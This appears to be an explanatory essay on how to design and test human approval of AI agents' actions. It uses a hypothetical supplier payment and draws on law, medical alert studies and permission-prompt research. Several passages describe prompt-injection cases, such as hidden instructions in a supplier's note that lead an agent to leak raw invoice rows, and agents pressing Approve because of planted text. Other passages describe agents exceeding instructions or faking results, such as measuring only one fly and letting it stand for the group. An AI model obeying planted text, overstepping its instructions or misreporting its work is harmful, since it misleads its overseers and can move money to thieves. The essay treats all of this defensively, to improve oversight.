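European data protection law does not treat silence as consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of the grounds on which an organisation may use someone's personal data. Recital 32, which deceptive.design reproduces, calls for a "clear affirmative act" and excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. In October 2019 the European Court of Justice confirmed in Planet49 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. National Law Review reports that Germany's Federal Supreme Court followed in May 2020, ending reliance on a German provision that many had read as letting websites track visitors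 for advertising unless they opted out.

A website cannot treat a visitor's scrolling or swiping through a page as agreement either, according to *Consent under GDPR* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The website could, however, ask the visitor to swipe a particular bar to agree to a stated use of their data. The finger movement may be the same, but people scroll to read, and the only reason to swipe that bar is to agree. This is close to Yee's principle that a person must act and understand the act as granting something.

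By this standard, a timeout that accepts the selected option resembles a pre-ticked box, and one that approves a plan after the reader leaves the page relies on inactivity. The regulators also require organisations to prove that they obtained consent to use data. A company could adopt the same rule for approvals. Anyone who claims that the manager approved the payment should have to produce a recorded decision, and the manager should not have to prove that opening the page was not approval.

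The analogy has limits. GDPR consent protects people's control over their own data, so they must be free to refuse without suffering for it. The finance manager decides about the company's money as part of a job, and the company can require a decision by the end of the day. People can also withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but the company can't reverse a payment once a thief has emptied the receiving account.

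Consent is also only one lawful ground for using data. A shop can use a customer's address to deliver an order without asking for separate consent, because it needs the address to carry out the contract. Similarly, a company can let an agent make small refunds under a standing rule without asking anyone each time. The law's treatment of silence does not forbid such rules, but it does suggest that a company relying on one should say so rather than ask for approval it has already assumed.

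### Test results that doctors opened but did not follow up

Hospitals have measured how often opening a message leads to action. Singh, Thomas and colleagues studied a US veterans' medical centre in Houston and its satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008 (*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*). Of 123,638 imaging tests, 1,196 produced alerts about abnormal results that needed action. Each alert went to the clinician who had ordered the test and sometimes also to the patient's regular doctor.

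Software recorded whether anyone opened each alert within two weeks. A reviewer who did not know whether the alert had been opened then searched the patient's record for a response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If the reviewer found none, the researchers usually phoned the clinician to ask whether someone had acted without writing it down. They counted a result as missed if nobody had acted within four weeks.

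Clinicians opened 979 alerts and left 217 unopened. They missed 7.3% of the results in the opened alerts and 9.7% of those in the unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Of the 92 results they missed, about 71 were in alerts they had opened. Follow-up of the 92 results led to 26 new diagnoses, including 11 of cancer.

Opening an alert also removed it from the clinician's list, so anyone who opened one and was then called away lost the reminder. A payment page can avoid this by clearing only the "unread" mark when the manager opens a request and keeping the request on the list until someone decides or the time limit passes.

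Singh and colleagues found that sending an alert to two people was associated with about twice the odds that nobody would follow up in time. They suggest that each recipient may have assumed the other was responsible. Seven of the clinicians they telephoned said, unprompted, that follow-up was somebody else's job. The study cannot prove that the second alert caused the failures, because the hospital sent it only in certain cases, for example when a trainee had ordered the test.

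Singh, Thomas and Sittig (2010), in *Notification of Abnormal Lab Test Results In An Electronic Medical Record*, concluded that automated alerts had not removed the danger of abnormal laboratory results going without follow-up. Rates of missed follow-up do not transfer easily to other settings. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites studies in which the share of abnormal results without proper follow-up ranged from 6.8% to 62%, partly because researchers defined follow-up differently.

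Some test results go unanswered because nobody knows they are responsible for them. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* begins with a child whose urine culture showed an infection. The team that sent the child home did not know the result was pending, and the child returned days later needing intensive care. The hospital found that staff took 8.4 days on average to mark such a result as "done", with departments ranging from 0.4 to 44 days. To avoid the same problem, each payment request should name one person who must decide by the deadline, even if others are also allowed to.

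### What an access log can prove

Hospital record systems log who opened a patient's record, when and from where, and which parts they viewed. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, these logs can be used as evidence in malpractice cases, for instance to establish whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later. Staff therefore have reason to care about what a log appears to show.

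*Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces some log entries. In one, a health worker opened a patient's test results at 6:37:33, and in the next, the same worker opened the list of orders at 6:39:27. The log would look the same whether the worker spent the 114 seconds in between studying the results or answering the telephone.

A missing entry can also mislead. In the Houston study, patients' records showed a response for 74 alerts that trainees had left unopened. The trainee who ordered the test had dealt with the result in 34 of those cases, and a different clinician had dealt with it in the other 40. Similarly, a finance manager might read the supplier's email in an ordinary mailbox and telephone the supplier without opening the request.

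For the supplier's payment, the log might contain these entries.

| Log entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50, notice delivered | The manager had a chance to learn of the request | Whether the manager noticed it |
| 10:14, page sent to the manager's session | Someone or something using that login requested the page | Who it was, what they read and what they thought |
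| 10:15, "I'm handling this" pressed | Someone using that login claimed the task | Whether they did any of it |
| 18:00, expired without a decision | Nobody approved or refused in time | Why |

None of these entries is evidence that the manager agreed to the payment. The first two may still matter if the company had already made the manager responsible for deciding by 18:00, since they suggest the manager had a chance to act. The responsibility comes from that assignment, which the company should record separately. Whether the assignment was reasonable also depends on how many other requests the manager had that day.

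AWS recommends logging each decision with its time and the reviewer's identity and reasons. The system should store these records separately from page views and never label a view "reviewed" or "acknowledged", so that an investigator searching for approvals does not also find page views.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not generally require someone to approve each action in advance. A system with a veto window could comply if the people overseeing it had enough time and information to intervene.

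The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Opening the match on a screen or failing to object does not count as confirmation. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, which includes some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

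These requirements do not apply yet. Under new dates that the European Union set in July 2026, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, because Annex III covers areas such as policing, hiring and credit scoring.

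Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before it can be used, so a person who leaves it to a colleague blocks the action. In Houston, where Singh and colleagues suspected confusion, a response from either clinician was enough, so nothing stopped each from leaving the result to the other. A company can also require two people to approve its largest payments. The page should name both approvers and show who has yet to decide, but hide the first person's answer until the second has given theirs.

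## Keeping requests few and clear enough to be read

The extra steps between viewing and approving add about ten minutes a day for a manager who reviews 20 requests. An agent that asks about every step can easily send ten times as many. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests take an hour and 40 minutes. A manager with other work to do will start approving requests without reading them, and a page that is harmless to read gives no protection if it goes unread. This is the most serious objection to separating viewing from approving, and figures from 2026 support it.

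### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A manager who reviewed 200 requests in one sitting would review 150 of them after the first 50.

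Fatigue explains only part of this, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early also let it through. They had come to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for most of its plans. In this mode, a model reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so together they would have stopped 943. Auto mode did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated check would also be a useful filter in the accounts department, but it can't recognise the voice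 of someone at the supplier.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. These rates aren't a fair measure of how carefully users review, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different result. But a plan describes an outcome the user cares about, while a permission prompt often shows one command out of dozens.

### Permission from acts people already perform

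Yee wrote in 2004 that security prompts interrupt what people use computers to do, such as writing to friends or managing money. People learn to see security as an obstacle and to dismiss prompts quickly and carelessly. Needless prompts also make them less likely to heed the important ones. Microsoft Outlook, for example, showed a virus warning whenever someone opened an attachment, with options to open the file or save it to disk. Yee presumed that people who saved the file would open it anyway.

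Yee calls this approach security by admonition. The alternative, security by designation, treats a person's act of specifying what they want as permission to do it. For example, attaching a file to an email both selects the file and allows the recipient to read it, so the computer has no reason to ask for confirmation.

Yee wanted to extend this to the way programs open files. Programs could normally open any of the user's files, and the dialog box for choosing a file passed the program only the file's name. Under Yee's proposal, a program would start with access only to its own files and some scratch space. The dialog box would then give it a reference that opened only the chosen file, much like the capabilities Hardy came to prefer. Users would choose files as before, but a virus could no longer reach their other files.

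Before asking the user whether an action is acceptable, designers should trace the action back to its origin to see how it was specified. If the finance manager selects an invoice, enters the account number and presses Pay, the manager has specified the payment. A further "Are you sure?" might catch a stray click, but the company would learn nothing new from it about what the manager wants. Yee's argument therefore counts against a separate approval step for tasks that a person starts.

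The new account number in the agent's $48,000 payment came from an email that a thief may have written. Nothing the manager did specified that number, and opening the request doesn't specify it either, so the system can't infer permission from an ordinary action and has to ask. Yee accepts that prompts are necessary when a user is likely to grant something they don't want, or when the system's permissions are too coarse to express what they do want.

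A person who did not start a request may still lack the context to judge it, as Yee pointed out. Having the manager phone the supplier and type in the account number helps. The manager then specifies where the money should go, as someone does by attaching a file, and the approval depends on that act as well as on pressing the button.

A user's instruction sometimes covers only part of a task. If a manager tells the agent to pay this month's invoices, that covers the invoices but not a change of bank account. The system can pay suppliers whose details match the records without asking again, and ask only about any whose details do not. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. They likewise recommend separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

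### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

The supplier's payment at least contains a visible warning, the changed account number. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests in which nothing looks wrong. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send email, and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

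A prompt that shows only the last step hides this. A full log contains it, but the reviewer has to work out which of the earlier entries matter. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen on four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The original instruction appears at the top in the user's own words.
2. Show the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from a trusted record of events, not from the agent's description.
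3. Combine the steps into a consequence. A statement just above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.
4. Make every claim checkable. The statement links to the events that support it, and the screen shows any gaps in the evidence.

The statement does not call the action a violation. The reviewer has to compare it with the instruction and decide.

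Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested four versions of the screen, with 20 people using each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half about harmful requests. The third and fourth versions contained the same facts, so any difference in their results should come from how the screen organised them.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
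|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence at all. After adjustment, the combined statement reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Organising the evidence may therefore have made no difference to decisions. The saving of about five seconds is better supported, since its interval just excludes zero.

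Even with the short description, the volunteer reviewers refused 45% of the harmful requests, far more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. The requests differed, but so did the task, because the volunteers only had to judge what the agent proposed. The finance manager is in a similar position to the volunteers when checking payments is a recognised part of the job, but in the testers' position when requests arrive during other work.

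At the 33.2 seconds per request shown in the table, carefully reviewing 200 requests would take about 111 minutes. The short description would cut that to 54 minutes, but reviewers who saw it approved more than half of the harmful requests.

The consequence statement carries its own risk, because the reviewer now relies on the software that writes it. That software tracks every file that the agent used, directly or indirectly, to make another, so renaming report.csv would not hide the raw rows. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. When it lost part of its record of events, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%.

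A confident but wrong statement could persuade a reviewer to approve a request they would otherwise have questioned. Hossain and colleagues consider the links to evidence essential for this reason, but they have not yet tested whether people catch false summaries. A single sentence may also sometimes be too short. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the statement.

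Half of the requests in the study were harmful, but in real use the share may be one in a hundred. If the rates in the bottom row of the table still held with so few harmful requests, a manager reviewing 200 requests would stop one or two harmful ones and refuse 28 legitimate ones. In practice, the manager would probably grow less suspicious after days without a harmful request, and would then refuse fewer requests, both harmful and legitimate.

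Some violations do not need to go to a reviewer. When the same software blocked every action it judged a violation or could not assess, harmful outcomes fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a reviewer, with a note of what evidence is missing.

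### When agent products ask

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit where it could operate, and 14 let users write rules for it. The authors argue that none of these methods combines strong protection with little effort. Frequent prompts wear people out, and limits tend to loosen over time because users click "always allow" and nothing tightens them again.

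In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and review by a model they could barely see or control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" created an email draft without asking. Skipping the question was reasonable, because anyone can delete a draft, but the label was misleading. If the accounts department lets some actions run without approval, its settings page should list them, so that the manager doesn't assume somebody approved each one.

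*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that sorts actions by whether they can be undone. Developers label each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without approval. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system requests approval first. Clicking a button may be either, so a language model looks at the particular click and decides whether a person needs to approve it.

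Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Three were annoyed at having to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves. Yee's complaint about prompts that ask people to confirm what they have just requested applies here.

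Participants welcomed some interruptions. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague, such as what their budget was for a restaurant, and two preferred to get several questions at once. Four wanted a third option besides approving and refusing. The study had only 12 participants and no real money at stake, so it can't show how often an agent should ask, but participants objected to particular questions more than to being asked at all.

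### Fewer prompts without more care

An obvious remedy is to let people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions a model had flagged. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

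The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who set rules blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who were asked about every action. The rules themselves let few of these actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 when the agent asked.

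The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel the system was already protecting them. They reported feeling in control, but so did the other groups. They also didn't save a reliable amount of time once Yan counted the time spent setting up the rules. The people who approved every action took about eight seconds on each, far less than the 30 seconds assumed above.

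Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, although it looks cautious. All the private-data actions in the test were unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it. The accounts department should settle as many cases as it can in advance, for instance by forbidding the agent to send bank details outside the company, so that no tired manager has to decide.

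### Reviewers without the means to review

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 paper from the research institute Data & Society, that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents. Users then take the blame for failures caused by other people's design choices. They say that overseeing an agent requires knowing what it can and cannot do, seeing its actions, having control over it, and having the chance to step in before a small error grows. In their experience, developers concentrate on the chance to step in, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work.

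In their example of what reviewers face without such an account, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Reading only the result isn't enough either. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. Its figures were close enough to pass the test, but it had measured only one fly and used it to represent the group. The researchers found this out only by checking how it had worked. Similarly, an agent could report the right total for a supplier's invoices by copying it from last month's statement.

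Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and the power to stop the work. For the finance manager, that means setting aside part of the day for reviews, being able to suspend the agent, and not having to answer to a sales director for every late payment. A better screen can't provide any of these, and without them the manager may approve a doubtful payment even when the screen displays it perfectly.

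### Choosing what to ask

The first way to reduce the number of requests is to allow harmless reads without approval. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and text searches without further checks. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which programmers can inspect and reverse with version control. A read can be harmful even if it changes nothing, so the test has to be stricter than that. Yan's participants, for example, had not asked the agent to read their private messages. In the accounts department, the agent could freely read the invoices and supplier records for its task, as long as it sends nothing outside the company.

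Related steps should form one request. To pay the supplier, the agent has to change the account number, match the invoice and schedule the transfer. In three separate prompts, each step would look routine, while a single request can show that $48,000 will go to an account nobody has used before. But if a request lists 60 payments and one has a new account number, the manager may miss it, so the system should present that payment separately.

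Facts the system has computed should come before the agent's reasons. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. When Anthropic left in the explanations and the results of the tool calls, the checker did worse on Anthropic's test of agents exceeding their instructions. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a finance manager, but people can be persuaded too. The page should therefore begin with "This account number changed today, after an email". The agent's assurance that the change is routine should appear further down, labelled as the agent's.

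The remaining questions should concern the actions that are hardest to reverse. Suppose the accounts agent's 200 daily requests divide as follows.

| Type of request | Number | What the system does | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and supplier records | 120 | Allows it | None |
| Drafting entries that a clerk can correct | 45 | Allows it and keeps the old version | None |
| Refunds of up to $20 to existing customers | 20 | Pays within the standing limits | None |
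| Payments to accounts already on file | 12 | Asks in one list | 6 minutes |
| Payments to new or changed accounts | 3 | Asks about each one separately | 30 minutes |

The manager now spends 36 minutes instead of 100, mostly on three phone calls. The list still allows 30 seconds for each payment, because grouping means the manager opens fewer pages but still has to read every payment. Bad requests also make up a larger share of the requests. If two of the 200 were fraudulent and both involved changed accounts, they would be among 15 requests, which gives the manager more reason to stay alert.

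The system shouldn't shorten the list further by learning from the manager's clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, not a lasting preference. If the system learned from them, a tired manager who approved 40 payments in a row would teach it to stop asking. They also recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. A manager who refused "any payment to this account" would not have to refuse the same transfer again if the agent split it into smaller amounts.

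The department also needs a daily limit on requests, because a thief who can influence the agent could hide one false payment among a hundred trivial requests. When the agent reaches the limit, the system should hold further requests and alert someone who can find out why there are so many. It should never approve the held requests to clear the queue.

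## Testing the review screen

In 2005, customers' pages began to disappear, and 37signals learned that its delete links were unsafe. The accounts department can run five tests on a copy of its payment system to look for such faults before any money moves. The copy should use the same software and settings as the real system but send its payments to a fake bank, a program that only records the instructions it receives. The tester fills the copy with invented payments, some with hostile emails and invoices.

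| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| View | Opens every request by every route and compares the system before and after | Only the changes permitted in advance appear |
| Network | Displays requests that contain outside images, scripts and links | Nothing contacts an outside address |
| Credential | Uses the viewing session to send every command that changes something | The server rejects them all |
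| Substitution | Changes one detail of an approved payment before it runs | The executor refuses to pay |
| Silence | Leaves requests undecided until their time limit passes | Every request expires and the fake bank receives nothing |

A badly built test can pass too, so the tester should begin each test with a control, a run whose correct result they already know.

### Running the five tests

For the view test, the tester saves everything that could change, including the payment records, scheduled jobs, outgoing mail, messages to the agent and the fake bank's log. The tester then opens a request and saves it all again. The two versions may differ only in ways the department has allowed in writing, such as a new line in the access log. The tester can check the test itself by running it on a page that secretly moves the deadline by one minute. If the comparison misses this change, the tester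 is not saving enough.

Tests should cover at least five routes: an ordinary click on the link, a chat program's preview, a mail scanner, a browser that runs scripts, and a phone. The script-running browser should press every button it can find while signed out. It should then reopen the pages while signed in as the manager, because Web Accelerator caused its damage while customers were logged in. This time it should press nothing, since buttons such as "I'm handling this" are meant to change something. Testing five routes with six payment states gives 30 combinations.

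Some effects appear hours later. A comparison made at 10:15 would miss the evening-release rule, for example. To catch such effects, the tester can start two identical copies, open the requests in only one, and move both clocks past the deadline. Every payment must end in the same state in both copies.

The network test needs a server that the tester controls outside the company. The tester puts an image, a script and a font from that server into a supplier's email, then displays the request while recording all traffic from the reviewer's computer and the company's own server. Recording only what the browser does would miss leaks like the one in Windows File Explorer. Looking up the outside server's name counts as a failure, because the lookup alone can tell the server's owner that someone has opened the message. The first run should be done with the firewall open, since a firewall can block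 the page's attempt to fetch the image and so hide the fault. As a control, the tester opens the same email in a mail program that loads images, then checks that the outside server logs the download.

In the credential test, the tester copies the cookies from the manager's reading session and uses them to send commands straight to the server: approve, refuse, edit, create a payment, and change a supplier's details. As a control, the tester sends the same commands from a session that is allowed to decide, to check that any rejection was due to missing permission and not a misspelt command. The tester should repeat the test with the credentials of the program that builds the previews.

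The tests should also have a browser agent open a request whose invoice contains an instruction to press Approve. In a reading session, the agent should find nothing it can approve. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes agents that pressed an approval button because of text planted in a page, without any person seeing the consent screen.

The substitution test changes each field in turn, including the account number, amount, currency and payment date. The executor's hash check should stop every altered payment. An unaltered payment must go through, because otherwise an executor that refused everything would pass. The hardest case is a change made after the executor has checked the payment but before it instructs the bank. The tester can add a pause at that point to make the change. If the executor reads the record again when it sends the money, the money will go to the substituted account.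 In this case, the executor passes if it either stops the payment or pays exactly what the manager approved.

For the silence test, the tester leaves some requests unopened, opens others, and half completes the approval form on a few. It is also worth restarting the server while these requests are pending, because a program that reloads unfinished work may run it. After the deadline, pressing Approve must have no effect, and the log must record that nobody decided. As a control, the tester approves another request one minute before the deadline.

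### Firefox's test of its upload dialog

Firefox asks for confirmation before a website can upload a whole folder. In 2024 an outside researcher found that this prompt lacked the delay Firefox uses to guard against badly timed clicks. Mozilla's *No clickjacking delay for the Directory Upload prompt* describes the demonstration, a clicking game like the one from 2002. The player's clicks also landed on the Mac's folder dialog and then on Firefox's Upload button, which sent the folder to the website.

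The repair switched on an existing setting for that one prompt. Zuehlcke, who wrote the repair, also extended the automated test that opens the prompt. It now makes these checks:

1. The Upload button starts disabled.
2. Cancel is the default button.
3. Cancel works from the start.
4. A tenth of a second after the delay should have ended, Upload works and Cancel still does.

People at Mozilla also repeated the game by hand and saw a delay of about two to three seconds. The automated test would not have measured that, because it checks the Upload button only twice, so a delay that ended after a hundredth of a second would pass. The accounts department's version should check again just before the second is up. It should also press Enter and confirm that the payment is still waiting, since the payment page should have no default button. A button's styling does not reliably show what Enter will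 do. A developer at Mozilla noticed that Chrome's upload prompt defaulted to Cancel although its styling suggested Upload.

Zuehlcke also had to change an older test, which accepted the dialog as soon as it opened. The new version waits until the button works and then accepts, as a browser agent could.

Another Firefox test checks that the delay restarts after the user switches to a different tab and back. Searchfox, a site for browsing Firefox's code, listed 40 failures of that test in 30 days. Timing tests can fail just because the test computer is slow, and developers who get used to such failures may ignore one caused by a real bug.

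### Planting bad requests among real ones

The screen could pass all five tests and the manager could still approve a payment to a thief. Asking reviewers how carefully they read will not establish whether they would catch it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully, but the researchers could not check this from the survey. Confidence is no better a measure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking an agent's work, and people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

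A more direct method is to plant a request that the tester knows to be bad and see whether the manager refuses it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies do this and report how often staff overrule flawed proposals planted among their agents' work. They point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside patients' samples. Their employer, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

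Airports have the most experience with this method. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

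The 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the combined images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed an object passing through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. The score is still useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher scores also do better in a certification test.

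A planted payment can be unrealistic too. If the tester always uses round amounts, or always sends the false invoice on a Monday, the manager will learn to recognise the tests. The tester could make better tests by copying old fraud attempts against the company and changing the names and numbers.

### Why rare problems are easy to miss

Frauds are much rarer than planted tests, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Its own analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications found that rarity made people more willing to answer that no target was there, but did not reliably reduce their ability to tell a target from other objects. Professional searchers showed the same pattern. In *The ultra-rare-item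 effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that people were very poor at detecting extremely rare items across millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening.

If rarity is the cause, planting extra targets should help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare letter among similar ones. In one experiment, planted displays made up a quarter of the total, and people found 75.6% of the other targets, compared with 68.0% without the planted displays. In another, people searched for two letters but the experimenters planted only one, and detection of the other letter did not improve. By analogy, a department whose only planted errors are changed account numbers should not expect its manager to get better at spotting duplicate invoices.

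Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a planted target, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a stronger tendency to say "nothing there". The difference probably arises because the two kinds of feedback affect how common people think targets are. When nearly every message confirms that nothing was wrong, people learn to expect no problems. Feedback given only on planted targets makes problems seem more common. The payment page should therefore show the manager the result of each planted request, but not a congratulatory message after every routine approval.

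Planting test cases does not always improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies tried in earlier work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. All these studies involved looking for objects in images, so the size of any benefit for payments is unknown. The stronger reason to plant requests is that the department otherwise has no way to find out how many bad payments its manager approves.

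### The cost in time and trust

Checking a changed account takes the finance manager about ten minutes, including the phone call. One planted request a week would therefore take little time, but it would give only about 50 results a year. If the manager refused 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate would run from about 78% to 97%. Making a quarter of the requests planted ones, as Becker and colleagues did, would mean adding five a day to the manager's 15 real ones. Those five would take 50 minutes, more than the 36 minutes the manager spends on the real ones. I think a small department would do better to plant one request a week and combine the results of several reviewers.

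A planted request must be harmless even if the manager approves it, so the executor needs a list of planted requests that it will never pay. Neither the manager nor the agent should be able to read this list. A real supplier that gets a phone call about an invented invoice may worry about its own security, so the tester should use suppliers that have agreed to take part.

Managers may resent tests that seem designed to catch them out, though Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners found their work more engaging when fake threats were inserted. A manager who expects punishment for approving a planted request can also stay safe by refusing genuine payments. The company should therefore announce that it plants requests, without saying which, and count wrongly refused payments as well as wrongly approved ones. It should reveal each test as soon as the manager has decided.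 If several managers miss the same planted request, the company should check the page for faults before it retrains anyone.

Planted requests can also show how much a second approver adds. If two people each miss 20% of bad requests independently, both will miss only 4%. But *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low share of bad cases can make the same mistakes. If they missed exactly the same requests, the pair would still miss 20%. Showing both approvers the same planted requests would show whether their joint miss rate is closer to 4% or 20%.

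### How many trials are enough

Software can run far more trials than a person, but a run without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain a rule of thumb for this situation. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

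p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 trials and no failures, the department can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were any higher, 300 trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 openings would go undetected in about 74% of 300-opening tests.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who had reported series of operations with no catastrophic blood vessel injuries. The smallest series they examined was consistent with a true injury rate as high as 12 in 100.

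The calculation assumes independent trials. Opening the same request 300 times in the same browser mostly repeats one trial, because software usually does the same thing each time. Opening each of the 30 combinations in the view test ten times also makes 300, with more variety, but that is only 60 openings per route, so the limit for any single route is about 5%. Testing each of the five routes 300 times takes 1,500 openings, which a program can finish in just over four hours at ten seconds each. If any opening fails, the tester should find the cause, fix it and start counting again.

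### An attacker who looks for the failing route

The 1% limit applies to openings that resemble the ones in the test, but a thief can choose a different kind. Suppose one of a review system's 1,000 combinations of route and content always releases the payment. A random opening releases it 0.1% of the time, but a thief who knows the faulty combination succeeds every time.

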